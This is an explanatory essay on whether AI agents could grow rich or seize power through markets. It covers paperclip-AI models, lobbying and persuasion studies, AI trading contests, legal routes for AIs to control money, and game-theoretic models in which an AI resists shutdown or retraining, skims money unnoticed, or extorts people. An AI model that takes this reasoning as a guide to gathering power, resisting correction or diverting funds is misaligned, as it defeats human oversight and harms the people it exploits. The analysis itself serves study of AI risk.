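The paperclip AI can still switch on an AI that researches better ways of making paperclips. A research AI has no power, so the paperclip AI can cut off its resources if necessary. The research AI won't switch on a power-gathering AI, for the same reason the paperclip AI won't. Gans concluded that such AIs would have to get all their resources through voluntary trade and could not make people worse off.

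That conclusion is too strong even if the rest is right, because voluntary trade can still harm people outside the trade, as when a paperclip factory pollutes a river. But the argument suggests that a cautious AI might prefer money to other kinds of power, because money has no goals of its own and can't turn on its owner the way a powerful new AI can.

In *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans (2018) explained that his reassuring argument fails if an AI can become more powerful by itself, because it then has no separate agent to fear. The original model again predicts a takeover, provided that gaining power takes few enough resources. In the longer paper, Gans calls such an AI "integrated", meaning that it can learn new skills while remaining committed to its original goal. He didn't claim to know whether an integrated AI is possible, and he thought researchers should concentrate on finding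 out.

The argument also fails if an AI can control the AIs it creates better than people can control AIs. For example, it might give a new AI the goal of gathering resources and handing them over. Gans doubted that this would work. Once the new AI had finished, it would have to decide whether to switch itself off. If it thought there was any chance of being needed again, it would stay on and might keep gathering power to prepare, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips.

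But the paperclip AI has an advantage here. People find it very hard to write down what they value, while the AI could perhaps copy its own goal into its successor. A perfect copy would pursue paperclips as strongly as the original. The goal might not survive further training or redesign, though, because a goal spread through the whole system is harder to copy selectively than one stored in a single file.

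The AI would not need to be certain of success either. Suppose it can make a million paperclips by working in a factory, or switch on a more powerful AI and get a trillion if that AI stays loyal and none if it doesn't. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should take the gamble whenever the chance of loyalty is better than one in a million. In Gans's proof, the paperclip AI is sure to lose everything, so this gamble never arises. An AI that valued each extra paperclip less than the last would be more cautious.

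Finally, a person might give an AI the goal of acquiring power. Gans considered this the greater danger, and his model does not rule it out.

### How much political power does money buy?

A rich AI, or its rich owner, would not necessarily become politically influential. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder report in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that candidates, parties and other organisations spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 1999–2000, while the federal government was spending roughly $1.8 trillion a year. If donations reliably bought even a small share of federal spending, companies ought to have given far more.

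The three political scientists reviewed about 40 earlier studies of whether donations from political action committees, which collect money for candidates, changed how legislators voted. In about three-quarters of the results, donations had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. A legislator's party and voters explained much more of the voting. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as other people give to charity. Such studies mainly measure votes, so they can miss a favour that a donor obtains before the vote, such as a helpful clause that nobody else notices in a bill.

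In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang studied the energy policies that the US Congress considered in 2007 and 2008 and how much energy companies and groups spent on lobbying. She estimated a model in which supporters and opponents of each policy choose how much to spend. Lobbying had a very small effect on the chance that a policy became law, but the average return on lobbying spending was more than 130 per cent.

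Lobbying that has only a small effect can still be profitable when a lot of money is at stake. Suppose a new law would be worth $1 billion to a company. If $1 million of lobbying raises the law's chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points, the expected benefit is $2.3 million, a return of 130 per cent. An AI with $1 million might reasonably lobby to change a particular regulation for the same reason. Kang's estimate gives much less support to a plan to buy control of a government, because opponents also lobby, and they have more reason to spend as the stakes rise.

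An AI might be able to persuade people more cheaply than it could pay them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. Both methods had larger effects than tailoring the arguments to the individual, but they also made the models less accurate.

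In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An AI with this ability could reverse the order in Tegmark's story and use persuasion to raise its first funds. Winning an election would be harder, because most voters, unlike participants in an experiment, haven't agreed to listen and avoid political messages when they can. An opposing campaign can also use a persuasive AI.

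AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million for the 2026 US elections. The network opposes what it regards as excessive regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. People in these companies decided to spend the money, so the donations are evidence about companies seeking influence, not about what an AI would want. The donations also partly work against each other, as opposing lobbyists did in Kang's study.

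Carvalho worries more about companies that become too important to refuse. He describes a deliberately extreme scenario in which governments, under pressure from foreign rivals, exempt AI developers from ordinary rules to speed up their work. The developers buy up much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and then become partners of the security services. At that point a developer could pressure a whole country by threatening to cut off its access to AI, as a union can by threatening a national strike, without having to win over legislators with donations.

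People would hold this power, at least at first, though an AI that later escaped their control might inherit much of it. Carvalho acknowledges that this part of his scenario depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competition. A country can ignore a threat to cut off its AI if another supplier sells something nearly as good.

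## Could an AI grow rich in a competitive market?

A business grows rich by selling things for more than they cost, and in a perfectly competitive market nobody can do that for long. Stories in which an AI gathers a fortune before pursuing its final goal therefore depend on weaker competition. Tegmark's Prometheus, for example, had no comparable AI to compete with.

### An AI that anyone can copy

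Suppose an AI does bookkeeping as well as a person who charges $50 an hour. It runs on a rented computer that costs $1 an hour, and anyone may copy it. The first firm to offer it charges $45 and takes the human bookkeeper's customers. Other firms then make copies and undercut one another until the price is just above $1, where another cut would mean a loss. The AI still does $50 worth of work in an hour, but customers now keep about $49 of that value. The rest covers the computer rental and a few cents of profit for the AI's owner, and none of it goes to the AI.

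The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to human minds copied into software in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He expected their wages to fall to roughly the cost of making and running another copy. Human bookkeepers' wages don't fall this way as long as they compete only with one another, because training a new bookkeeper takes years.

A shortage of computers would keep the price higher. If there were only enough machines for a million hours of this work a day, and customers wanted five million at $1, customers would bid the price up. But most of the gain would go to whoever owned the computers, because firms with identical AIs would compete to rent them. Developers also have to recover their training costs. A developer that spent $100 million on training and expects to sell 100 million hours needs to charge an extra $1 an hour to break even. It will probably keep the AI secret,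 so that rivals have to build their own.

If nobody else could build such an AI, the owner could still charge $45 an hour and keep $44 of it before development costs. The AI would get none of this unless it diverted some. If 100 million copies each held back one cent an hour, they would collect $1 million an hour. But a firm with an honest copy could charge a cent less, so the thefts would last only while customers and owners failed to notice them.

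To make a fortune, an AI needs an ability that its rivals lack and some way to keep the money. If it trades in financial markets, it also needs to find prices that do not already reflect what it knows.

### Can AIs beat market prices?

Prediction markets are the clearest example of why knowledge alone would not make an AI rich. A contract pays $1 if some event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies that traders put the chance at about 60 per cent. An AI that agrees with them can expect no profit from trading. If it correctly puts the chance at 70 per cent, it can buy at 60 cents and make an average of 10 cents per contract, less trading costs.

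*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, an exchange for such contracts. The models could search the web and keep notes, and were told to make as much profit as possible. They made 2,916 trades, and all six lost money. Those that did more research did no better. The same models also traded for four weeks on Polymarket, where they could choose from every contract on offer, and lost much less. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 won 71 per cent of its settled bets there but still lost 1.9 per cent overall, which can happen when a trader pays too much for its bets.

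The start-up Nof1 began its Alpha Arena contest in October 2025 by having six AI models trade cryptocurrencies. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models received prices and other market figures but no news, and they could use leverage (betting more money than they had). Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22 per cent in 17 days and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5 per cent, while the other four lost between 31 and 63 per cent. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the same two winners but puts the four losses at 42 to 59 per cent.

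Leverage made luck very important. In one trade that Nof1 published, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,300 in its account and bought contracts on $67,000 of bitcoin. It made more than $1,700 when the price rose by less than 3 per cent. Its account was up 23 per cent after just over two days but, by Sina's figures, finished the season down 31 per cent.

In the next season, eight models traded contracts based on US technology stocks in four parallel contests. One contest had no special rules, one imposed strict limits on losses, one showed the models how their rivals were doing, and one allowed high leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable.

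| Contest | Models | Length | Results in profit | Overall return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 6 | 17 days | 2 of 6 | −28% on average |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | 8, in four contests | about 2 weeks | 6 of 32 | about −33% |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 6 | 57 days | 0 of 6 | −24% on average |
| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | 6 (one made no trades) | 4 weeks | 0 of 6 | −1% on average |

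These samples are small, and the 32 results all come from the same two weeks, so a single fall in technology stocks could have affected most of them. A few winners are also weak evidence of skill. If eight models each had an independent one-in-five chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup>). The blog Flat Circle, which ThinkAdvisor cites, followed 11 trading contests and found at least one winner in each, but the median model made money in only two. Success did not last either. Grok 4.20 was the best model in Alpha Arena's second set of contests, but the version that traded on Kalshi a few weeks later lost 20 per cent.

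Even a large profit can come from something other than superior knowledge. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a simulation, covering January 2024 to April 2026, in which a team from Tsinghua University had ten models trade Chinese shares. The team hid the companies' identities so that the models could not remember which shares had risen. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85 per cent, against 37 per cent for the market index. The team then subtracted the part of each model's return that came from the general kinds of share it held. The remainder, which was the gain from picking individual shares, was 0.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and negative for the other nine.

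The contests used models from 2025 and early 2026, and an AI inside a good hedge fund would have better data and cheaper trades. ThinkAdvisor also quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, who knew of no AI trading program with a lasting advantage but expected anyone who built one to keep quiet about it. So the contests are fair evidence that publicly available AIs do not reliably beat the market, but much weaker evidence about one firm's private AI.

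Wide access also makes an advantage harder to keep. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes private investors who run teams of Claude agents from a laptop. The US head of Moomoo, a trading platform, estimated that agents might carry out about 20 per cent of the platform's trading by the end of 2026. If a model used by thousands of people identifies a cheap share, they will all try to buy it, and its price will soon rise until it is no longer cheap.

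### Who would own the money?

An AI that earned a fortune could not legally own it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes that AI systems have no rights or responsibilities under existing law. Anything Luna's shop earns, for example, belongs to Andon Labs.

Some American states have gone further and passed laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have considered or passed such laws, beginning with Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In February 2026 a committee of Missouri's House voted 10 to 0 for a bill that, according to BillTrack50's summary, would bar AIs from owning property. In April both houses of Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that excludes AI systems from the definition of a natural person, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI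 Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). A bill before the Ohio Legislature would exclude AI systems from the definition of "person". It would also stop AIs from managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. According to AI Frontiers, these laws change little for now, and their main effect is to prevent judges from recognising AIs as persons later.

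In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court held that a machine cannot be an author under copyright law. It reasoned in part that the law assumes an author can own property, because the author is normally the first owner of a copyright.

But an AI might control money without owning it. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a way to do this with a limited liability company, an American type of company whose owners are its "members":

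1. A person sets up the company and becomes its only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the AI decides.
3. She puts money into the company and resigns, which leaves it with no members.

The company still owns the money, and the AI directs the company. State law often dissolves a company that has had no members for some months, but Bayern argued that a suitable agreement could prevent this. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept the arrangement, and a ban on AI executives, like the one proposed in Ohio, might block it.

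A simpler method is to find a nominee, a person who holds the money in her own name and follows the AI's orders. But the nominee might keep the money, and the AI could not sue her. It would need to give her some other reason to obey, such as the promise of further payments. Cryptocurrency requires no nominee, because anyone who knows the secret key can spend the coins. But the company that runs the AI's computers might find the key and take the money, and again the AI could not sue.

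An AI may find it easier to gain control of other people's money than to grow rich itself. Company boards already routinely delegate power, as Lisi observed in his essay for Edge. An AI that ran a company for its board could direct billions of dollars it didn't own, for as long as the board allowed it.

According to AI Frontiers, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that letting advanced AIs hold property and make contracts could be useful because the legal system could then hold them accountable. An AI with its own money could pay for the damage it did and save the rest.

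### Growing rich by saving

Perfect competition removes rent, but investors still earn an ordinary return. An AI that kept its earnings could therefore grow rich without special skill, by spending less than everyone else. This is one form of market selection, the process by which traders who save more or invest better own a growing share of wealth.

Suppose an AI owns 1 per cent of all wealth and spends nothing. Everyone else spends 5 per cent of their wealth each year, and everyone earns the same return. At the start, the AI has $1 for every $99 the others have. This ratio grows by a factor of 1/0.95 each year, whatever the return, because the return raises both sides equally. The AI owns half of all wealth when (1/0.95)<sup>*t*</sup> = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / −ln 0.95, or about 90 years.

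The table compares this case with smaller starting shares, and with an AI that earns 15 per cent a year while everyone else earns 5 per cent.

| AI's starting share of wealth | Years to own half, at equal returns | Years to own half, at 15% against 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 180 | 65 |
| 0.0001% | 269 | 97 |

Saving alone is slow, especially for an AI that starts with little, and it works only if the AI spends nothing. If electricity and repairs used up 5 per cent of its wealth each year, or its owner withdrew that much, its share would never rise above 1 per cent. To save, Omohundro's chess robot would have to postpone spending money on extra games, perhaps for decades, which is roughly what seeking wealth first means.

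An AI would not have to want wealth to grow rich. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms which make profits survive, whether through foresight or luck. In the same way, a thrifty AI with no interest in money could come to own a great deal of it, if nobody took it away.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out some of the conditions in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). In their model, traders can bet on or insure against every possible event, and the economy does not grow without limit. In a simple version, each trader has a score of ln *β* − *D*. The trader's patience, *β*, is the weight it gives to spending next year relative to spending this year. The number *D* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and is zero for a perfect forecaster. Any trader whose score is below the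 highest eventually loses almost all of its share of wealth.

For example, suppose an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening each year. A person with a *β* of 0.95 knows this, so her score is ln 0.95, or −0.051. An AI with a *β* of 0.99 wrongly believes the chance is 50 per cent, which makes its *D* about 0.020. Its score is −0.010 − 0.020, or −0.030. This is higher than the person's score, so in the long run the AI owns almost everything, even though she forecasts better. This is relevant to the trading contests because a patient AI could do badly at predicting prices and still outlast people who predict them well.

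Real markets don't meet all of these conditions. Nobody can insure against every event, so a poor forecaster may survive or even gain. Governments can also tax a growing fortune or confiscate it, and they have plenty of time to do so in 90 years. Where selection operates, it rewards saving and accurate forecasting. It rewards honesty only if cheating loses money, since a trader who cheats and gets away with it has more to invest.

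### People and machines in one economy

Most economic models treat people as agents and machines as their tools. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) treats the two alike. In this model, people and machines both supply work, and both use up resources, such as food for people and electricity for machines, to maintain themselves or to multiply. The machines behave as if they had preferences, but they need not be conscious.

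Korinek writes total output as *Y* = *F*(*A*<sup>h</sup>*L*<sup>h</sup>, *A*<sup>m</sup>*L*<sup>m</sup>, *T*). *L* is the amount of work that humans (h) or machines (m) do, and *A* is how productive that work is. *T* is something nobody can make more of, such as land. Humans and machines together use all the output, so *X*<sup>h</sup> + *X*<sup>m</sup> = *Y*, where *X* is the amount each uses.

Suppose each extra machine uses up two units of output a year. If it produces only one unit, people have one unit less, and the two groups compete for resources. If it produces five, three units are left over, but people benefit only if they can claim them. In Korinek's model, each side's share depends partly on how much it owned at the start and how fast it accumulates more, and machines may accumulate faster because they are more productive or more patient. They might also gain resources outside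 the market, by outwitting people or by force. Korinek's example is a computer virus, which uses other people's computers without paying.

The danger for people is that AI could push down their wages while competing with them for resources such as land. Once a copyable AI does bookkeeping for $1 an hour, a human bookkeeper can't charge much more for the same work, and so earns only about $40 for a 40-hour week. That income has to pay for food and housing, which need land and energy that data centres also use. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's fear that without new policies most people would eventually fall below subsistence. The policies he listed were a regular income for everyone, property that only humans may hold, and efforts to steer technology in a better direction.

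Korinek thought this process might have begun already. He regarded firms such as Google and Facebook as the clearest examples of artificial agents so far, and pointed to the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. This evidence is weak, because people own these firms and use what the servers produce. Companies would have built the same server farms if people had wanted more videos and searches. Korinek's later slides, *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2026), describe a progression from tool to adviser to agent to autonomous actor. His model fits autonomous actors best, because only they would clearly use resources for purposes of their own.

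Another economist, Wim Naudé, was less worried. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argued that AIs built to maximise expected utility pose little threat because they are restricted to "small worlds", narrow settings with known outcomes and probabilities. That was a reasonable description of most AI systems in 2022, but it fits an agent like Luna less well, since nobody could list everything that might happen in a shop.

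### One AI far ahead, or many equals

An AI far ahead of its rivals could earn enormous profits for its owner. If the owner sold a million hours of its work a day at $45 an hour, and each hour cost $1 to run, the profit would be $44 million a day, or $4.4 billion over a lead of 100 days. The AI would earn less from trading than its skill might suggest, because its own purchases would push prices up and other traders may stop dealing with someone who always wins. For example, if a contract worth 70 cents sells for 60, but sellers offer only 10,000 at that price, buying them all brings an expected profit of $1,000. The AI could extend its lead by using its income to improve faster than rivals could copy it, but it would first have to persuade its owner to spend the money that way or get control of the money itself.

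When many AIs are equal, none earns a rent, and one can outgrow the others only by saving more or being luckier. They might still grow rich as a group. A million equal AIs that together owned 1 per cent of all wealth and spent nothing would own half of it after the same 90 years, although each would hold only one part in two million. Competition among them would not stop them from outbidding people for land and energy. If people owned the AIs, the returns would go to the owners, who could spend them on food and housing. People who owned no AIs would need some other income.

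## Why might competition keep AI agents benign?

People who expect competition to restrain AI think it can do so even if the AI lacks good values. A garage owner who cares only about money may still fit sound brakes, because he wants his customers to come back. The same motive would be enough for an AI agent running the garage.

The argument has to change as AIs become stronger. An agent that runs a shop or a garage can lose its customers, and a court can fine its owner. An AI that could defy courts and armies would need some other reason to leave people alone, and economists have proposed several.

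### Reputation

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm that doesn't value honesty would keep promises that no court could enforce. They concluded that the firm must make enough extra profit on honest sales, called the reputation premium, for losing its customers to be worse than keeping its promises. Similarly, Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths earn more than other workers of equal skill because people trust them with precious metals.

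A simplified version of the model shows how large the premium must be. Suppose an AI agent services a customer's car once a year and earns a premium of *m* each time. It can save *s* by fitting worn-out parts. The customer finds out with probability *q*, and if she does, she never comes back. The interest rate is *r*.

1. Cheating once gains the agent *s* now.
2. If the customer finds out, the agent loses *m* every year from next year on. An income of *m* a year forever is worth *m*/*r* today, so the expected loss is *qm*/*r*.
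3. Honesty pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. This means *qm*/*r* ≥ *s*, or *m* ≥ *rs*/*q*.

If using worn-out parts saves $20 and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the premium must be at least $2 when customers always find out, and at least $40 when they find out one time in twenty. Customers may not think good parts are worth an extra $40. Klein and Leffler noted that they will then buy only the lowest quality, which they can check for themselves.

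Frequent trade lowers the premium needed to keep the agent honest. If it sold to the same customer every week, a week's interest would be only about 0.2 per cent, and a premium of 4 cents a sale would be enough if she always found out when it cheated. AI agents that traded with one another many times a day would need even less, provided they could check what they had bought.

But perfect competition removes the premium. The AI bookkeeper that anyone can copy sells its work for just over $1 an hour, so its owner loses almost nothing if customers leave. Klein and Leffler found that firms with no sunk investments (money they can't recover by selling their assets) always cheat at the perfectly competitive price. Customers foresee this and won't pay for any quality they can't check before buying.

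Customers can solve this problem by distrusting low prices, which lets honest firms earn a premium. The premium attracts new firms, but they can't win customers by charging less. Instead they spend money on things that would become worthless if they lost their good name, such as advertising, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. In the example, a premium of $2 a year is worth $20 today, so a garage could spend $20 per customer on its name and still earn an ordinary return. Cheating would save it $20 but destroy an investment worth $20.

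A large AI developer's brand would lose some of its value if one of the developer's agents swindled people, but somebody who runs an anonymous copy of a free model has no brand to lose. Klein and Leffler assumed that customers know which firm they are buying from and that a disgraced firm can't start again under a new name. But AI agents could easily change names unless somebody verified their identities.

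Copying creates a further problem, because a cheat can take on extra customers before its reputation collapses. Suppose customers always find out after a year. An honest agent's premiums, including this year's, are worth 11*m* today. An agent that serves *k* times as many customers and cheats them all gets *k*(*m* + 20) but no premiums after that. If *k* is five, the premium needed to keep the agent honest rises from $2 to about $17, and if *k* is eleven, no premium is enough. Klein and Leffler thought such rapid growth unlikely, because most firms' costs rise steeply when they expand. An AI agent that can copy itself in minutes has less trouble expanding, though it would still have to find the customers.

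A seller that is about to close also has little to lose by cheating. If everyone knows the closing date, customers will expect the seller to cheat in its last year and won't pay a premium that year. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An AI agent with an announced retirement date has this problem, but the company that runs it doesn't, as long as it expects to continue with a newer model.

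The premium also goes to the company, not the agent, so the company has a reason to watch its agent closely. The agent has no reason to protect the premium unless its training or instructions make it care about the company's profits. And reputation doesn't prevent defects that customers never discover, or protect strangers whom the work harms.

### Shared law

A court can punish a seller even if its customers would never have come back. Robin Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* argued that people should worry less about whether future machines share their values and more about whether people and machines can live under the same institutions. Hanson was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected disaster if a powerful AI had the wrong values, even if it was merely indifferent to human survival.

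Hanson replied that people have long kept the peace with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. Strangers need to understand each other's language and know what behaviour to expect, but they don't need to share values, so a vegetarian can rent a flat from a butcher.

Hanson took more seriously the fear that rich AIs might outbid people for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. Shared values would make this worse, because AIs that preferred mountains would not compete for sea views. Horses suffered badly when cars arrived, since most could no longer earn their keep. Hanson thought that modest savings and secure property rights, which horses lacked, could protect people's descendants from a similar fate.

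He also worried about war and theft, but he thought preventing them depends much more on binding commitments and monitoring others than on sympathy between the parties.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with them. A person gains a lot from buying things on world markets, but would gain much more if everyone in the world economy wanted above all to please her. Hanson accepted that values make some difference. His case is strongest if nobody knows how to give an AI the right values, because a court needs to know only what the AI has done.

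A more serious objection is that law protects people only if powerful AIs obey it, and they might obey it only in their dealings with one another. Hanson's advice seems designed to prevent this. He wanted AIs to settle disputes with each other through the same institutions they use with people, with as few formal distinctions between AIs and people as possible. He also wanted the two groups to live among each other so that alliances would include both. An AI that robbed people would then weaken the courts that protected its own property. This would deter it only until AIs found an easy way to set up separate courts.

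### Giving AIs something to lose

Fines don't deter an AI that owns nothing and expects its owner to replace it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) therefore proposes giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who injures them. The proposal is meant for AIs roughly as capable as people, which might win a fight against humanity but could not be sure of winning.

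A developer has a reason to shut down or retrain an AI that pursues goals of its own, and the AI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein count both shutdown and retraining as attacks on the AI, and give the two sides these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

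Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000. If neither had attacked, each would have got 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computer time to use as it liked. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Property rights let the AI keep its payment, and its right to sue discourages people from destroying the AI.

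This calculation counts gains in the distant future as fully as gains today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean more deals were needed. But the discounted value of a constant income has a limit, however long the income lasts. At 10 per cent a year, a gain of 3 every day forever is worth about 11,500 today, well above 5,000. The same gain every week is worth only about 1,600, so attacking would be worth more however long the trade lasted. The limit would be higher if the trade grew more valuable over time.

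Each side must also trust the other enough to start trading. An AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to the AI, it should trade as long as it thinks the chance that people will attack is below five in six. If lasting trade is worth only 5,001, that chance must be below about one in a thousand.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade encourages peace between groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These groups have similar abilities, so the evidence applies more to AIs of moderate power than to much stronger ones. Their proposal does not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep secrets, because a sudden increase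 in AIs' power could make an attack attractive again.

### An AI too strong to punish

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considered a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare, and needs zinc, which people own. Gans relied on the AI's fear of other AIs it might create, whereas Thompson assumed that the AI could control them.

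Thompson began with an AI that governments can still punish. The AI decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The numbers below are illustrative, but they rank the outcomes in the same order as Thompson's payoffs.

| Outcome | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
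| AI buys the zinc | 15 | 60 |
| AI steals, people do nothing | 100 | −80 |
| AI steals, people punish it | −50 | −30 |

People punish a theft because they lose 30 if they punish it and 80 if they put up with it. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If people lost 90 by punishing, they would put up with the theft, so the AI would steal. Thompson concluded that even an AI that cares nothing for people will obey the law when the threat of punishment is credible. In the model, people notice every theft. If they noticed and punished only half, stealing would be worth 25 on average, and the AI would steal.

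In the next model, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but it has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, much as residents can leave a town with high taxes. The AI can take everything at once, or it can skim, which means taking little enough each year that they don't move production.

Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, *L* what it can still take each year after people have left, and *T* what it gets each year by skimming. The AI's patience, *δ*, is the weight it gives to next year's zinc relative to this year's. Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *δL*/(1 − *δ*). Skimming is at least as good when *δ*(*S* − *L*) ≥ *S* − *T*. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *L* is 20, the AI skims when its patience is at least 0.75.

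| AI's patience (*δ*) | Value of skimming | Value of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 480 |

This AI never buys zinc, because honest trade would bring it only 15 a year, less than it could steal even after people had left. Instead it extorts people, but not so much that it ruins them. Thompson claims that people would avoid catastrophe this way, not that the AI would be benign.

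People may also be unable to leave. They can't take a mine with them, and an AI strong enough to take everything could probably close its borders, as East Germany did in 1961. Even if people escaped to a rival AI, they would gain only if it stole less than the one they had left. The rivals might also collude.

**A single ruler.** Thompson next considered people who can't leave the rule of a single AI, which can tax them as heavily as it likes. But people who lose everything have little reason to mine zinc next year, so a patient AI leaves them enough to keep working. The economist Mancur Olson had made the same argument about human autocrats. The condition is the same as before, with taxes in place of skimming. Such an AI might also limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate, to encourage people to open new mines.

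Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But its patience would depend on how long it expected to stay in charge, which might be much shorter than its software could last. An AI that thinks a rival will seize its mines next year has a good reason to empty them now. So although competition between powerful AIs could help people by letting them leave one AI for another, it could also harm them by making each AI rush to use up resources.

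**Trade on credit.** Thompson's last model gives the AI only one chance to take zinc, so it has no future taxes to protect. People can respond by mining only what they need to live on. That leaves almost nothing to steal, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson adapted the idea from Peter Leeson's work on how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits.

Suppose buying zinc is worth 15 to the AI, ignoring people and doing something else is worth 9, and stealing people's few supplies is worth 2. If the AI pays in advance, it must wait for the zinc, which makes the zinc worth less to it. The AI will pay if the zinc keeps at least 60 per cent of its value, since 60 per cent of 15 is 9. A less patient AI ignores people, who then live at subsistence level. People who have taken the payment deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would seize their supplies.

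In the model, the AI can't take its payment back, because the model ends when people deliver, and it can't force people to mine. A real AI that strong could probably do both. Thompson treats slavery as a version of the single ruler's taxes, and argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased output. That would limit pointless cruelty but leave people enslaved.

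According to Thompson, the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is too impatient to care about what they would produce later.

### When people have nothing to sell

Skimming, taxing and paying in advance make sense for an AI only while people produce something it wants and can't make more cheaply itself. Suppose the AI could seize the zinc mine and have robots run it at a profit of 45 a year, compared with the 40 it collects in taxes. With a patience of 0.95, taxing the miners is still worth 800, but taking everything and bringing in robots is worth 955. More patience would only strengthen the AI's reason to replace the miners, because it would give more weight to the robots' extra 5 a year.

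Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone slower than yourself can be profitable if your own time is valuable enough. Suppose an AI can earn $500 from an hour of computer time, and would need that hour to repair a server. A person would need all day to repair it but would charge $200. The AI saves $300 by hiring her, and it would save more if its computer time became more valuable.

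Salib and Goldstein also rely on this principle, and they explain when it fails. An AI short of computer chips can gain by hiring people, because people don't need chips to live. But an AI short of energy competes with people for something they need. If the energy that keeps the repairer alive for a day could run the AI's computers for two hours, it is worth $1,000 to the AI, which would do better to take the energy and repair the server itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail in this case. They also exclude AIs strong enough to be sure of overpowering humanity.

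People could sell land and minerals instead of labor, but they can sell each plot only once. Thompson suggests that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to reduce any harm it did as a side effect. But people can pay an AI only if they have something it wants, and an AI that doesn't need human workers may still want people's land.

The savings Hanson recommended would support people without paid work, as they support pensioners today. But Thompson's patient ruler would not protect these people, because it spares property only to keep its owners producing. They would depend on AIs respecting property for some other reason, such as wanting the same courts to protect the AIs' own property.

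## What has to be true of a market for competition to work?

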